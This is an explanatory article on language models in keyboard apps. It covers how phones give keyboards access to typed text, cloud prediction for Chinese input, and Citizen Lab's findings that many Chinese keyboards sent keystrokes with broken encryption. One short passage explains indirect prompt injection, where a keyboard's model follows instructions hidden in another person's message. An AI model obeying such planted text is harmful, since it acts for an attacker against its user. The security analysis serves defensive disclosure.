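# Risks of language models in keyboard apps and input methods

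## How typed text reaches an app, and what a language model adds

An input method is software that turns key presses, swipes or speech into text and passes that text to the app in use. A keyboard app is an input method with on-screen keys. Because the same keyboard opens in nearly every app on a phone, it handles searches, private messages, notes and passwords. Input methods have long corrected spelling, completed words and, in languages such as Chinese, turned spelled-out sounds into characters. More recently, companies have added large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, to rewrite drafts, tidy dictated speech and compose replies. These features need more of the user's text than older keyboards did, and often other people's text too.

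### The path of a key press

When a person taps a message box on an Android phone, Android starts the keyboard and gives it a description of the field before the person types anything. According to Google's *EditorInfo*, this description can include the type of content (ordinary text, a phone number, a password), the hint shown in the empty box, the name of the software package that owns the field, and any text already before and after the cursor. Google recommends that apps supply the complete text at this point so that the keyboard needs fewer separate requests. If the text is too long, the system may trim it, giving priority to the words before the cursor.

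When a user taps "h" on an on-screen keyboard, the keyboard receives the tap, and the app receives nothing until the keyboard passes something on. Google's *Create an input method* explains that the keyboard can show a half-finished word in the field as provisional text, offer candidates (characters, words or phrases for the user to pick), and then commit the final text. It can also delete characters on either side of the cursor and replace them with others, which is all that autocorrect requires. Android sends key presses from a physical keyboard to the input method first too, and the input method can handle them itself or forward them.

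An app, such as a browser in private mode, can set a flag requesting that the keyboard not learn from what the user types in a field. But Google warns developers that the flag "is not a guarantee" and that some keyboards may not respect it. Marking a field as a password field does not hide the password from the keyboard, because the keyboard has to produce the characters.

On an iPhone, a third-party keyboard runs in an isolated process with no direct access to the text field. Apple's *Creating a custom keyboard* describes a "proxy" through which the keyboard can still read selected text and the words around the cursor, and can insert or delete characters. The keyboard can also learn what kind of layout the field calls for, according to Apple's *UIInputViewController*. An app may refuse third-party keyboards, and Apple suggests that banking apps and apps covered by the US health privacy rule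 might do so. Whether a keyboard may send what it reads over the network depends on a permission called Full Access.

Desktop systems give input methods at least as much access. In Windows, Microsoft calls the input method a "text service", and all communication between it and the application passes through a manager that is part of the operating system and that outside software cannot replace. The text service can read text from the application as well as write to it, and Microsoft's *Why Use Text Services Framework?* advertises "continuous access to the document buffer", the working copy of the text in memory. On a Mac, one input method serves many programs and creates a separate controller for each input session a program opens, as Apple's *IMKInputController* explains.

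Firefox, for example, keeps a copy of all the text in the active editing box ready, because an input method may ask for all of it. Mozilla's *IME handling guide* says this copy "may be too big" and notes that Microsoft Word avoids the problem by treating paragraphs separately. The concern there is speed and memory, but treating paragraphs separately would also reduce how much an input method can read at once.

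### Why Chinese and Japanese typing needs prediction

*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) estimates that about 2 billion people rely on input systems that work differently from Latin-script typing. Many of them first spell out a sound and then choose its written form. In a Japanese example from Mozilla's guide, a user types "watasinonamaehanakanodesu", and the input method displays it in kana, the Japanese script for syllables. When the user presses the Convert key, the software splits the string into three parts and proposes 私の ("my"), 名前は ("name is") and 中野です ("Nakano"). If one part is wrong, the user moves to it and picks another candidate from a list.

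Mandarin typing works the same way, usually with pinyin, the official spelling of Chinese in Latin letters. The syllable "shi" can stand for 是 (is), 十 (ten), 事 (matter), 市 (city) and many other characters. *Open Vocabulary Learning for Neural Chinese Pinyin IME* (2018) counts only about 500 pinyin syllables for more than 6,000 common characters. The boundaries between syllables are also uncertain. *Exploring and Adapting Chinese GPT to Pinyin Input Method* (2022) gives the example "jianshi", which can be split as "ji an shi" (集安市, the city of Ji'an) or "jian shi" (见识, experience).

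Context removes most of this ambiguity. In the data behind *Decoupling recognition and transcription in Mandarin ASR* (2021), a paper on speech recognition, a single syllable without its tone mark matches 23.83 characters on average. Of the six-syllable strings, 97.6% match only one sequence of characters. People who type Chinese rarely enter tones, though, and they often abbreviate, typing "w m" for "wo men" (we). Each omitted letter brings back some of the ambiguity, so the software has to predict the intended characters more accurately.

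Chinese keyboards often offer cloud prediction, which sends what the user is typing to a server, where a more powerful model returns candidates. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that studies digital surveillance, says this is because phones could not always run the bigger models that better predictions need. Its 2024 guidance, *Chinese Keyboard App Vulnerabilities Explained*, calls cloud prediction "a massive privacy tradeoff" and compares keyboards that use it to keyloggers, programs that record every key a person presses. Typing Chinese requires some kind of prediction, but it doesn't have to run on a server. The guidance pointed worried users to Google's Gboard and Apple's built-in iPhone keyboard, which it classed as not cloud-based.

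### From word lists to large language models

The simplest predictors look words up in a list. T9, the system on older mobile phones, put several letters on each number key and worked out which words fitted the keys pressed. It needed to read only the current word. Statistical models called n-grams estimated the next word or character from the few before it, and small neural networks later took over some of this prediction. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *PERT*, report that the limited capacity of n-grams and older neural networks held back the conversion of pinyin into Chinese characters. Their team at Huawei got significantly better results with a Transformer, the design that large language models also use, and improved them further by adding an n-gram model and an outside word list.

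At this stage, what the user types still constrains the output. The pinyin system in *Exploring and Adapting Chinese GPT* uses the characters already in the sentence and the new pinyin to choose the next characters, each of which must match the typed pronunciation. A wrong guess for "shi" would therefore be another character pronounced "shi" rather than an unrelated sentence.

*3-KEY-INPUT* (Kimura, 2026) tested how well context can make up for limited typing information by spreading the alphabet over three keys. A keyboard with N keys supplies at most log₂ N bits per press. If that is less than the uncertainty per character about the intended text, given its context, no software can recover the text without errors. English carries roughly 1.1 bits per character, so two keys, which supply 1.0 bit, are too few, while three supply about 1.58. In a test on 300 English sentences, 21.6% of the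 characters recovered with a word list alone were wrong. Adding GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, reduced this to 14.2%, and GPT-4o, a far larger one, reduced it to 9.5%.

This was an offline calculation, and nobody typed on the three keys. The results were also about twice as bad for technical sentences as for business ones. Still, the formula explains why keyboards with better models tend to read more context. Lowering H(X | C) saves the user key presses, and the obvious ways to lower it are to use a stronger model and to supply more context. Kimura's timings also suggest why makers might run the model on a server. GPT-4o, running remotely, took about one second per sentence. o1 was more accurate but took about 80 seconds, which is far too slow for typing. A small model on a local machine got 29.5% of characters wrong in a 30-sentence trial, though Kimura cautions against a direct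 comparison.

Large language models also took on jobs in which the keys hardly constrain the output. Each job comes with its own appetite for text:

- **Rewriting and proofreading** require the whole passage. Apple opened its Writing Tools to developers for testing in July 2024, and Apple now offers a feature that checks grammar and spelling "virtually anywhere you type". A rewriting tool can wait until the user asks for it, whereas a continuous checker has to read along.
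- **Speech** requires the recording, false starts included. If the model also tidies the result, it must decide which of the speaker's words to drop.
- **Replies** require the other person's messages. Google's *Generate smart replies with ML Kit on iOS*, a guide for app developers, asks them to pass in a log of recent messages, from which a model on the phone proposes up to three answers.

Suggested replies are older than the current models. MacRumors' *Apple enhanced QuickType keyboard in iOS 10* (June 2016) described an iPhone keyboard that offered to send the user's location when a friend texted "Where are you?". Models now take in more of the conversation and write more of the reply. In February 2025 Apple documented a way for messaging and mail apps to pass the context of a thread to Apple's language models and insert the generated answer. Suggested replies are an extreme case in Kimura's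 terms, because a tap on one of three supplies at most 1.58 bits of information for the entire message, and the rest comes from the model and the conversation.

### One private message under four designs

Suppose Ana writes to her sister Lena, "Any news from the doctor?", and Lena wants to answer, "Biopsy on Tuesday, please don't tell Mum." The chat app will send the finished answer to Ana whichever keyboard Lena uses. The table lists what else leaves Lena's phone because of the keyboard, assuming rewriting and drafting happen on a server. Screen context, in the last row, means text or images on the screen that the keyboard's model reads to write a suggestion.

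| Design | What the model reads | What leaves the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Local prediction | The current word and the words before it | Nothing from the message |
| Cloud prediction | The same | Lena's key presses as she types, plus any earlier words the server uses |
| Rewriting on request | The whole draft and her instruction, such as "make it gentler" | The draft and the instruction, when she presses the button |
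| Drafting from screen context | Ana's question, earlier messages and names in view | All of that, possibly before Lena has typed a word |

With cloud prediction, the word "biopsy" reaches the server even if Lena deletes it and sends nothing. Rewriting on request sends the server more text at once, but only when she chooses. Drafting from the screen also sends Ana's words, though Ana chose neither the keyboard nor the feature.

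The "nothing" in the first row needs qualifying, because a keyboard that predicts locally may still send telemetry, meaning data about how people use the app. It may also keep a typing memory, a stored record of what the user has typed or facts drawn from it. If "biopsy" enters that record and the record later syncs to an account, the word leaves the phone then. The last two designs do not strictly need a server. *HUOZIIME* (2026), for example, presents a personalised Chinese keyboard whose language model runs on the phone, though its ethics statement acknowledges that the stored traces "may remain vulnerable if a device is compromised".

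### The products of 2025 and 2026

In China, the companies behind the large chatbots now make keyboards. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, launched one named after its Doubao assistant in November 2025, and Alibaba followed with a Qwen keyboard in May 2026. By late September 2026, the Doubao keyboard ran on iPhones, Android phones, Huawei's HarmonyOS NEXT, Macs and Windows computers, according to *豆包输入法大更新，AI 最自然的入口回到了键盘* (2026), a hands-on report from the Chinese technology outlet ifanr. The keyboard uses a large model for typing, and it also tidies text and transcribes speech. Transcription also works offline once the user has downloaded a speech model.

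ifanr's reviewer was most taken with the syncing. A user who logs in on a phone and a computer gets the same personal word list on both, with names, technical terms and project code names included, and can copy text or images on one device and paste them on the other. That is plainly convenient for someone who types the same odd words all day. It also makes the typing memory and the clipboard part of an online account, where the older kind of personal dictionary could stay on one machine.

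Google announced Rambler on May 12, 2026, in *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* (Brooks, 2026). This Gboard feature turns rambling speech, even in several languages at once, into a concise message. Google planned to release it that summer, starting with the latest Samsung Galaxy and Google Pixel phones. Brooks, a Google vice president, promised that the phone shows when Rambler is on and that Google does not store the audio. The storage promise does not cover the finished text. Other Gboard features from 2026 use what is on the screen.

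Apple has built similar functions into the iPhone. A user in Messages can tap a suggested reply in the keyboard, and Apple's model then drafts the answer in the text field. For iOS 27, MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence introduces contextual call and Messages features* reported one-tap suggestions that depend on the content of a conversation, such as searching the photo library when a friend asks for pictures. Apple's guide to the reply feature lists the iPhone 15 Pro as the oldest supported model, and Google reserves Gemini Intelligence for its "most advanced devices". But because these tools come from the companies that make the phones and their operating systems, many people will get a language model in their keyboard when they replace an old handset, without having looked for one.

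### Exposure, steering and injected instructions

Exposure means typed text reaches someone who should not have it: an eavesdropper on the network, the keyboard's maker, or a thief who gets into the phone. Any input method can cause it, with or without a language model, but a model that needs more context gives the maker a reason to have the keyboard collect and send more text.

Steering means that suggestions change what people write, and perhaps what they think, whether or not anyone intended it. A whole drafted sentence leaves far more room for steering than a pinyin candidate, which must match the typed sounds.

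A newer risk is what security researchers call indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in a message or web page and the model follows them, although its user never gave them. This can happen because a language model receives its instructions as text and can treat other text it processes as instructions too. A T9 word list is not vulnerable to this attack, but a keyboard's language model becomes vulnerable once it processes text that someone other than the user wrote, as any feature that answers messages must.

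## What Apple and Android let a keyboard do

Apple and Google both let people replace the phone's keyboard with one from another company, and both show a warning first. On an iPhone, the new keyboard can't access the internet until the user turns on Full Access, whereas on Android, a keyboard that requests internet access gets it at installation.

### The iPhone before and after Full Access

A third-party iPhone keyboard comes inside an ordinary app, which the user installs before adding the keyboard in Settings. At this stage the keyboard runs in what Apple's *Supporting extensions in iOS, iPadOS, macOS, and visionOS* calls "a very restrictive sandbox". The system blocks the keyboard's access to the network, to services that might use the network on its behalf, and to programming functions that could send typing data out.

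A keyboard can still work within these limits. According to Apple's *App Extension Programming Guide*, the system supplies a dictionary of common words, the user's text shortcuts, and first and last names from the address book for autocorrection. The keyboard also has its own small storage area, but its developer cannot collect the contents.

The keyboard can go online only after the developer requests "open access", Apple's technical name for Full Access, and the user turns it on. The keyboard can then send key presses to a server, share storage with the app it came in, and use that app to sync its word list through iCloud. Location and contacts each need a further permission.

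When a user turns on Full Access, Apple warns that the keyboard can transmit credit card numbers and passwords, according to *What Apple's full access warning actually means*, a help page from the writing-assistant company Grammarly. The warning is too strong for most passwords, because the iPhone switches to Apple's keyboard when the user taps a field that an app has marked as secure (the kind that shows dots) and switches back at the next ordinary field. The iPhone also does this for phone number fields. Both rules apply whether or not Full Access is on.

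This protection depends on the app's developer marking the field. *AI Keyboard Privacy on iOS*, by Auri, which sells an AI keyboard, notes that many apps mark their card fields as secure but that iOS does not require this. A password that someone types into a note or texts to a relative passes through the third-party keyboard like any other text.

*Third-party iPhone keyboards vs your iOS application security*, by the security consultancy Securing, reports that iOS has sometimes let keyboards give themselves Full Access without the user's consent.

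### Apple's rules for keyboard makers

Apple's reviewers also check apps against the company's *App Review Guidelines* before they reach users. The guidelines, last updated in February 2026, require a keyboard to keep working without Full Access and to offer a way to switch to the next keyboard. A keyboard may collect data about what the user does only to "enhance the functionality" of the keyboard on that device. These rules also cover iPhone apps that developers distribute outside the App Store in the European Union and Japan. The first rule is old. The 2014 guidelines, which the Apple news site iClarified reproduced, already said Apple would reject keyboards that stopped working without a network.

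A newer Apple rule requires apps to disclose where they will share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and to get explicit permission first. *Apple App Store AI Data Sharing Guidelines*, a blog post by the software-testing company QAwerk, dates this wording to November 2025 and reports that Google added a matching requirement for Android apps in July 2026.

Apple's reviewers enforce the rule at least sometimes. In *iOS App Review*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the maker of an app called Tenkobo posted a rejection notice for an app that used Google's Gemini. The reviewer wanted the app to explain what data it sent and to whom, and to ask permission before sending it. The developer protested that the app already did all this.

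A reviewer can check a consent screen this way but can't see what happens afterwards on the company's servers. The collection rule has the same weakness, since "enhancing" a predictive keyboard could cover a lot of typing data.

### Android: the network first, then the warning

Android sorts permissions by risk. Mohsen and Shehab (2013) explain in *Android Keylogging Threat* that it grants "normal" permissions automatically at installation and asks the user only about "dangerous" ones. Internet access is a "normal" permission. The developer lists it in a file inside the app, and Android grants it without a prompt, as the security executive Lenny Zeltser describes in *Security of Third-Party Keyboard Apps on Mobile Devices*.

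The user then has to enable the keyboard in Settings and select it. At this point Android warns that the keyboard "may be able to collect all the text you type", including passwords and credit card numbers. Android has no separate Full Access switch. The warning accurately describes what a keyboard can read, but it doesn't show whether the keyboard can upload that text. Someone whose phone came with a keyboard already set up has no reason to go through this step.

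Unlike the iPhone, Android does not switch keyboards for password fields. Google leaves it to keyboard makers to hide the characters, and reminds them to offer plenty of punctuation for typing passwords.

Keyboards can also ignore the flag an app sets to ask them not to learn from a text field. The developers of Briar, a messaging app, set it on all their text fields anyway, but called this a partial solution in *Set "no personalized learning" flag for all text input*.

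An Android app also has less control over which keyboard its users use. *PINPOINT* (2019) notes that apps could not control this choice and that Google relied on users to choose wisely. It proposes running sensitive apps with a separate list of input methods, so that a banking app would not offer a keyboard the user had been tricked into installing.

On both systems, a password manager can keep some passwords away from the keyboard by filling in the login field directly. Employers can go further by blocking unapproved keyboards on managed Android phones and in managed iPhone apps.

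### What language models add to the choice

Once a keyboard has network access, neither system lets the user limit which text it sends, when it sends it, or which company's model receives it. Suppose Lena, who was answering Ana's question about the doctor, turns on Full Access to get a button that makes her messages gentler. The keyboard can then also use the network while she types in her notes and her search box. The maker may promise to send only the drafts she selects, and may keep that promise, but the iPhone does not enforce it. Android has no equivalent of the Full Access switch.

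With Full Access off, users of Auri's keyboard, for example, can still type, swipe and get autocorrection in English. They lose all six writing tools, including grammar correction, paraphrasing, translation and email replies, as well as dictation and the language packs for anything other than English. Apple's rule allows this because it requires only that the keyboard itself keep working.

According to Auri, plain typing sends nothing even with Full Access on, and a writing tool sends only the draft or selection the user runs it on. The company's permission screen also tells users that Auri cannot access password fields and does not collect what they type. iOS enforces the password restriction for fields marked as secure, but the promise not to collect typing is company policy, as Auri explains on its own page.

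Full Access is a coarse switch, so a user who wants a purely local feature may also have to give the keyboard network access. Auri, for example, offers a dictation engine that transcribes English on the phone, after a download of about 460 MB, and sends no audio anywhere, but it still requires Full Access. Auri does not explain why, but the reason may be Apple's design. A keyboard cannot use the microphone, even with Full Access, so its companion app has to do the recording, and the keyboard needs Full Access to share storage with that app.

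Apple also limits how much memory a keyboard may use and shuts down any keyboard that exceeds the limit, which makes it harder to fit a language model inside the keyboard itself.

Like Auri's maker, other companies have built their writing tools around servers. *HUOZIIME* classes the AI features of Microsoft's SwiftKey and Baidu's keyboard as "cloud-first". That comparison comes from researchers presenting a local alternative, who had some interest in the contrast. Zeltser reaches a similar conclusion from other products, including Grammarly's keyboard and CleverType, which routes text through hosted models such as ChatGPT. He writes that for these keyboards, "opting out of the data flow means opting out of the features".

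Android users face the same trade-off when they choose which keyboard to install. In *Why I stopped using Google Keyboard and went all-in on FUTO Keyboard*, Shah (2026) describes switching from Gboard to a keyboard that does everything on the phone, including voice typing. He gave up syncing between devices and every tool for proofreading, rephrasing or changing tone.

### What keyboards request and what users understand

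Mohsen and Shehab extracted the permission lists of 125 keyboards from Google Play. They found that 85% requested at least one permission and 48.8% requested internet access. Permission to read contacts was requested by 43.2%, and permission to record audio by 30.4%. One keyboard, with at least half a million downloads and a rating of 4.6 out of 5, requested 49 permissions.

Two years later, *Keyboard or keylogger* (2015) examined 139 Google Play keyboards and classed 84 as potential keyloggers. The researchers also built a test keylogger that captured sensitive typing on 81 of 100 popular websites.

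Both studies measured what keyboards could do, and neither showed that the apps were stealing text. They are also more than a decade old, and the share of keyboards requesting internet access may well be higher now that so many features run on servers.

There is less evidence on whether people understand the keyboard warnings. In *Investigating the keylogging threat in android*, Mohsen, Shehab and Bello-Ogunu (2016) used an app to inspect participants' phones and survey them, and also questioned keyboard developers. They concluded that Android's security settings, together with the choices of users and developers, made keylogging a highly probable threat, and that educating users could reduce it.

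Research on permissions in general gives reason to doubt that warnings teach users much. Robinson and Weir (2015), in *Understanding Android Security*, cite earlier research in which 17% of participants paid attention to permissions during installation. Only 3% of people in an internet survey could answer the comprehension questions. Android has since changed its permission screens, so the exact figures matter less than how few people noticed or understood the permissions.

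A more recent study, *(Mis-)Informed Consent* (2026), asked people with limited literacy about app permissions. Most of them (28 people) did not recall ever seeing a request, and seven still said so after the researchers showed them a standard Android example. Often someone else had set up the phone and answered the prompts. A keyboard warning appears when someone enables the keyboard, so if another person does this, the owner may never see the warning, and better wording would not help.

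Longer disclosures seem to help somewhat. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Google Play Store's Privacy Transparency Channels* (2025), 190 participants looked at a dating or news app. After reading only the app's description, about 52% agreed with a statement that they understood its privacy practices. That rose to 78.9% after they read Google Play's data safety section, 84.7% after the privacy policy and 70.0% after the permission list. But participants were judging their own understanding, which may have been wrong, and the researchers had directed them to pages that many people skip. Google also leaves developers responsible for the accuracy of their data safety declarations.

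Some people understand the risk well enough and accept it. In a poll attached to Shah's article, 51% of 268 votes were for the answer that the reader did not really trust Gboard with everything they typed but used it anyway. Readers chose whether to vote, so the poll is weak evidence about Android users in general, but it suggests that a clearer warning would not change everyone's behaviour.

### The case for the present design

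Apple argues that third-party keyboards offer languages and ways of typing that the iPhone lacks, and that a developer's servers can improve prediction and the interpretation of taps. Its design keeps the basic keyboard private by default and lets the user decide whether the extra features are worth the loss of privacy. Google also presents its system as a way to offer alternative input methods, including speech, that work across the whole phone.

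Android's approach to password fields also helps people who depend on a special keyboard because of a disability. They can keep using it to enter passwords, whereas iPhones don't allow it in those fields, where a typing mistake could lock them out.

Finer control would also be difficult to build. A phone can detect that a keyboard is sending data, but if the keyboard encrypts the data first, the phone cannot easily determine whether it contains one selected paragraph or a day's typing.

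Strict limits can also backfire. In *Custom keyboard*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user complains that keyboards cannot use the microphone, so some keep a recording session open in their companion app, which can leave the microphone available between dictations. The user would prefer a keyboard microphone permission that iOS could switch on and off with each dictation.

Android could keep third-party keyboards offline until the user allows network access, as the iPhone does by default. This wouldn't require solving the harder problem of controlling what a keyboard sends. The arguments above are fair objections to a perfect filter, but they aren't reasons for Android to grant network access without asking.

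### Which of the other cases permissions could have prevented

An iPhone user who left Full Access off would have lost cloud prediction, but their key presses would not have travelled over the badly encrypted connections of Chinese cloud keyboards. No phone permission could have secured the database that the keyboard company ai.type left exposed, though a user who refused access to contacts could have kept their address book out of it. Permissions also don't settle what a company may collect, which laws such as China's 2021 rule on keyboard data can limit.

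Android's warning mentions only typed text, so it would not alert users that Gboard uses what is on the screen. Permissions do not prevent biased suggestions, which a model can produce offline. They also would not stop a model from following instructions hidden in a message, although a keyboard without network access would have fewer ways to send the user's text to an attacker.

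## Chinese cloud keyboards that exposed keystrokes on the network

In 2023 and 2024, Citizen Lab showed that network eavesdroppers could read what people typed on most of the popular Chinese keyboards. The keyboards sent typed text to a server for cloud prediction but encrypted it badly or not at all. Companies have since fixed most of the flaws. Keyboards with language models also send text to a server, often much more of it.

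### Sogou in 2023

Citizen Lab began with Sogou Input Method, a Tencent product with more than 450 million monthly users and a share of about 70% of Chinese input method users. In May 2023 the researchers downloaded the latest Windows, Android and iPhone versions. Citizen Lab's *Please Do Not Make It Public* (2023) describes how they studied the apps' code, watched them run and recorded their network traffic.

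Sogou's developers built their own encryption system, EncryptWall, which sent encrypted data inside ordinary web requests. It used a standard cipher, but an attacker could alter an encrypted message, send it to the server and learn about the message's contents from the reply. Cryptographers had known about this type of attack since 2002, and TLS, the encryption that websites use, had defences against it by 2003. On Windows and Android, the researchers could recover text as the user typed it.

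The iPhone version generated its keys so predictably that its custom encryption was the weakest of the three. But every EncryptWall request the researchers saw from it was also encrypted with TLS, and they knew of no way to read those requests.

Some of the exposed messages contained far more than the latest key presses. When an Android user tapped a magnifying glass icon, apparently for searching memes and animations, Sogou sent all the text in the current field and the name of the app in use. Another message listed every app on the phone, and Citizen Lab could not tell what feature this was for. According to the South China Morning Post, Sogou told the researchers that it sent typed text to the cloud to use larger vocabularies there and to run a built-in search engine.

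Citizen Lab emailed Tencent on May 31 and tried again through the company's security portal on June 16. Tencent dismissed the risk in its first reply. Eighteen hours later it apologised, said it was working on the problem and asked the researchers not to make it public. Some of Tencent's later emails did not arrive, probably because China's national firewall interferes with lookups of Citizen Lab's domain.

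Tencent first changed the server's error messages, which stopped the Windows attack but only part of the Android one. By July 20 it had released versions for all three systems that used TLS to fix the reported flaws. Citizen Lab published its findings on August 9.

### Nine vendors in 2024

Knockel, Wang and Reichert (2024), in *The not-so-silent type*, extended Citizen Lab's work to nine vendors. Tencent, Baidu and iFlytek develop keyboard apps. The other six make phones and install keyboards on them, often customised versions of the Sogou, Baidu or iFlytek apps.

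The researchers collected the latest versions of the keyboards between August and November 2023. They tested the Android apps and, where available, the iPhone and Windows versions. To test the phone makers' keyboards, they bought devices intended for mainland China, installed all available updates and turned on cloud prediction. They then studied the code and traffic much as they had with Sogou. Gboard and Apple's keyboard had no cloud prediction to test.

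Apps from eight of the nine vendors, all except Huawei, had flaws that let the researchers recover typed text in full. In one test, they typed "nihaocanyoureadthis" into Windows Notepad using Baidu's keyboard and recovered both the phrase and the program's name from the network traffic.

In the table, a passive attack requires only a recording of the traffic. An active attack also requires the eavesdropper to send messages to the keyboard's server. "Weaknesses" means faulty encryption that the researchers could not fully break.

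| Vendor | Keyboards tested | Findings in 2023 | Status on April 1, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | QQ Pinyin for Android and Windows | Active attack on both | Not fixed |
| Baidu | Android, iPhone and Windows | Passive attack on Windows; weaknesses on the other two | Worst flaw fixed; weaknesses on all three |
| iFlytek | Android, iPhone and Windows | Passive attack on Android; no known flaw on the other two | Fixed |
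| Samsung | Its own, Sogou (default) and Baidu | Passive attack on its own and Baidu | Its own fixed; weaknesses in Baidu |
| Huawei | Its own (default) and Sogou | No known flaw | No known flaw |
| Xiaomi | Sogou (default), Baidu and iFlytek | Active attack on Sogou; passive attack on the other two | Sogou and iFlytek fixed; weaknesses in Baidu |
| OPPO | Baidu (default) and Sogou | Passive attack on Baidu; active attack on Sogou | Sogou fixed; weaknesses in Baidu |
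| Vivo | Its own (default) and Sogou | Active attack on Sogou | Fixed |
| Honor | Baidu (default) | Passive attack | Not fixed |

According to one passage in the report, a passive eavesdropper could exploit apps from all eight vendors, but the detailed results list only active attacks for Tencent and Vivo. The table follows the detailed results.

### How the encryption failed

Samsung's own keyboard sent key presses to Sogou's server without any encryption when pinyin was selected on the Chinese edition of the device. The researchers did not see it contact cloud servers on the global edition or with another language selected.

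Most of the other vulnerable apps used home-made encryption in which the same key encrypts and decrypts a message. That can work if only the user's device and the server know the key. But Baidu's Windows keyboard, and the Baidu keyboards on the Samsung, Xiaomi, OPPO and Honor devices, used a fixed key that was the same in every copy. Anyone who studied one copy could find the key and use it to read other people's messages.

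iFlytek's Android keyboard made a key for each request, but based it on information that travelled openly with the message. It also used DES, an old cipher with known weaknesses.

Baidu's newer protocol, in its own Android and iPhone apps, was considerably better. It combined a public key belonging to the server with a random key pair generated on the phone. The researchers could not recover typed text from it, but they found several weaknesses:

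- The same encryption key could stay in use for more than 24 hours, so repeated text could produce repeated patterns in the encrypted data.
- The protocol had no secure way to detect tampering.
- If someone ever obtained the server's private key, they could read messages recorded in the past.

### What TLS does differently

An app that uses TLS does not need to contain a secret key. When it connects, the server proves its identity with a certificate from an authority that the device trusts. The app and the server then exchange data that lets each calculate the same temporary keys without sending those keys across the network. Studying a copy of the app does not reveal them.

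TLS also detects altered messages, and its modern versions keep recorded traffic unreadable even if someone later steals the server's long-term private key. Many researchers examine TLS and its widely used implementations, so serious flaws are more likely to be found than in a scheme that one company designed for itself.

An app can still use TLS badly, for example by accepting a certificate without checking it. Even when TLS works, an observer can usually see which server a phone contacts, when, and roughly how much data it sends.

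### The eavesdropper and the keyboard company

According to Citizen Lab, possible eavesdroppers included the user's internet provider, the operator of a VPN (a service that routes traffic through its own servers) and other people on the same Wi-Fi network. EFF, a US digital rights group, also lists anyone with access to routers further along the path. Properly used TLS encryption prevents all of them from reading the text.

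The keyboard company can still read what users type, because its server has to decrypt the text to return candidates. Even after Tencent's fixes, Sogou sent typed text from users anywhere in the world to servers in mainland China, under Chinese jurisdiction. Users who want to keep their words from the company need to turn off cloud prediction or choose a keyboard that processes text on the device.

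An encrypted messaging app such as Signal does not protect against either problem, because it encrypts a message only after the keyboard has handled the words. By then, a cloud keyboard may already have sent them over the network.

### How many people, and whether anyone was listening

The estimate of up to one billion affected users comes from market shares. Sogou, Baidu and iFlytek together held more than 95% of China's market for third-party keyboards. Honor, OPPO and Xiaomi, whose default keyboards were vulnerable, accounted for nearly half of the Chinese smartphone market in 2023.

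Knockel and colleagues say in one place that around a billion people used third-party keyboards and in another that more than 780 million did. One billion is best read as an upper limit on how many were exposed, because some people had versions without a known flaw, such as iFlytek's iPhone app, and others would not have turned on cloud prediction. 95% of the lower figure is about 740 million people. If half of them had used a vulnerable version with cloud prediction on, 370 million people would have been exposed.

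The researchers also raised the possibility of mass surveillance. Leaked documents show that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, built a tool to exploit weak encryption in UC Browser, another Chinese app. The tool collected details that identified users' devices, SIM cards and accounts. Knockel and colleagues infer that these agencies could have read traffic from most of the vulnerable keyboards and would have wanted to. They consider Sogou-based keyboards a less likely target, because an active attack would send messages that Sogou might notice.

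This is evidence of capability and motive, but the researchers did not show that anyone had intercepted users' keystrokes on a mass scale. They acknowledge that we may never know whether this happened without another leak. Their claim that many users "may continue to be under mass surveillance" goes beyond their evidence.

A lack of known victims isn't very reassuring, though, since someone who only records traffic leaves no trace on the phone or the server. Anyone who stored traffic from the keyboards that were open to passive attack could still decrypt it years later, even if the keyboards have since been updated.

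### What the vendors did

The web edition of Citizen Lab's *The Not-So-Silent Type* (2024) reproduces the correspondence with the vendors. iFlytek did not answer two English emails in September 2023. On November 3, Citizen Lab wrote again with a Chinese subject line and summary, and the next day iFlytek switched its server to HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic with TLS. Because the mistake was in the server's configuration, users did not need to update anything. iFlytek said it had chosen DES to balance speed and security when handling huge numbers of requests.

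Samsung began releasing a fix for its own keyboard on November 21, about five weeks after Citizen Lab's first email. OPPO fixed its Sogou keyboard on its newest operating system first and said older systems would take longer. Vivo and Xiaomi never replied, but by April 2024 the researchers' attacks no longer worked on their keyboards.

Tencent asked for until the end of March 2024 to secure its other active products, and Citizen Lab agreed to wait. On April 1, QQ Pinyin was still vulnerable. This may be because Tencent's promise excluded products it no longer supported, and QQ Pinyin had received no updates since 2020. However, people could still download it.

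Honor told Citizen Lab to raise the problem with Baidu, its supplier. Baidu replied only on April 24, 2024, the day after the report came out, and apologised for missing emails sent to its business address. It said that it had fixed the Honor version in September 2023 and that Honor was releasing the update in stages with new versions of its operating system. Citizen Lab's Honor phone still had the vulnerable version in March 2024. Both could be true, since a supplier can finish a fix long before it reaches a particular phone.

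Baidu also defended its newer encryption, saying that cloud prediction involves many small, urgent requests and that its protocol can send text immediately, without the opening exchange that a new TLS connection normally needs. The protocol also saves a few bytes per message. According to Baidu, users notice the difference most on subways and in remote areas with poor coverage.

Baidu was right that nobody had shown how to read text protected by the newer protocol, and a slow keyboard is a nuisance. But it could have reduced the delay by keeping a TLS connection open and reusing it for many requests. Citizen Lab also recommended QUIC, a standard protocol that has TLS built in and connects faster. Because typed text is so sensitive, Baidu should have had to show that the standard options were too slow before relying on its own protocol.

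### Why fixes did not reach every phone

Fixing the original app did not automatically fix the versions that phone makers had customised. Tencent had fixed the flaw in Sogou by July 2023, but the researchers later found it in the Sogou keyboards on Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo phones.

Some devices also made it hard to install an available update. The Honor phone had no way to update its default keyboard through the app store. Samsung's store required users to sign in to a Samsung account to receive keyboard security updates. The test tablet could not get a newer Baidu keyboard because it was in Canada, which Samsung fixed by adding the keyboard to its global store. On other phones, users first had to update the whole operating system, which may be impossible on a model that its maker no longer supports.

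Updating the keyboard is not enough in these cases. Citizen Lab advised people who used QQ Pinyin or Honor's Baidu keyboard to switch to another keyboard, and advised against using Baidu's keyboards in general because of their remaining weaknesses.

### Why so many developers made the same mistake

Some vendors licensed keyboards from others, but several development teams independently built bad encryption, so no single piece of shared code explains the failures. Knockel and colleagues find it unlikely that the Chinese government ordered backdoors. The government could already seek access to the text on servers in China, and the flaws also exposed that text to foreign spies and criminals. Chinese authorities had also been trying to improve app security.

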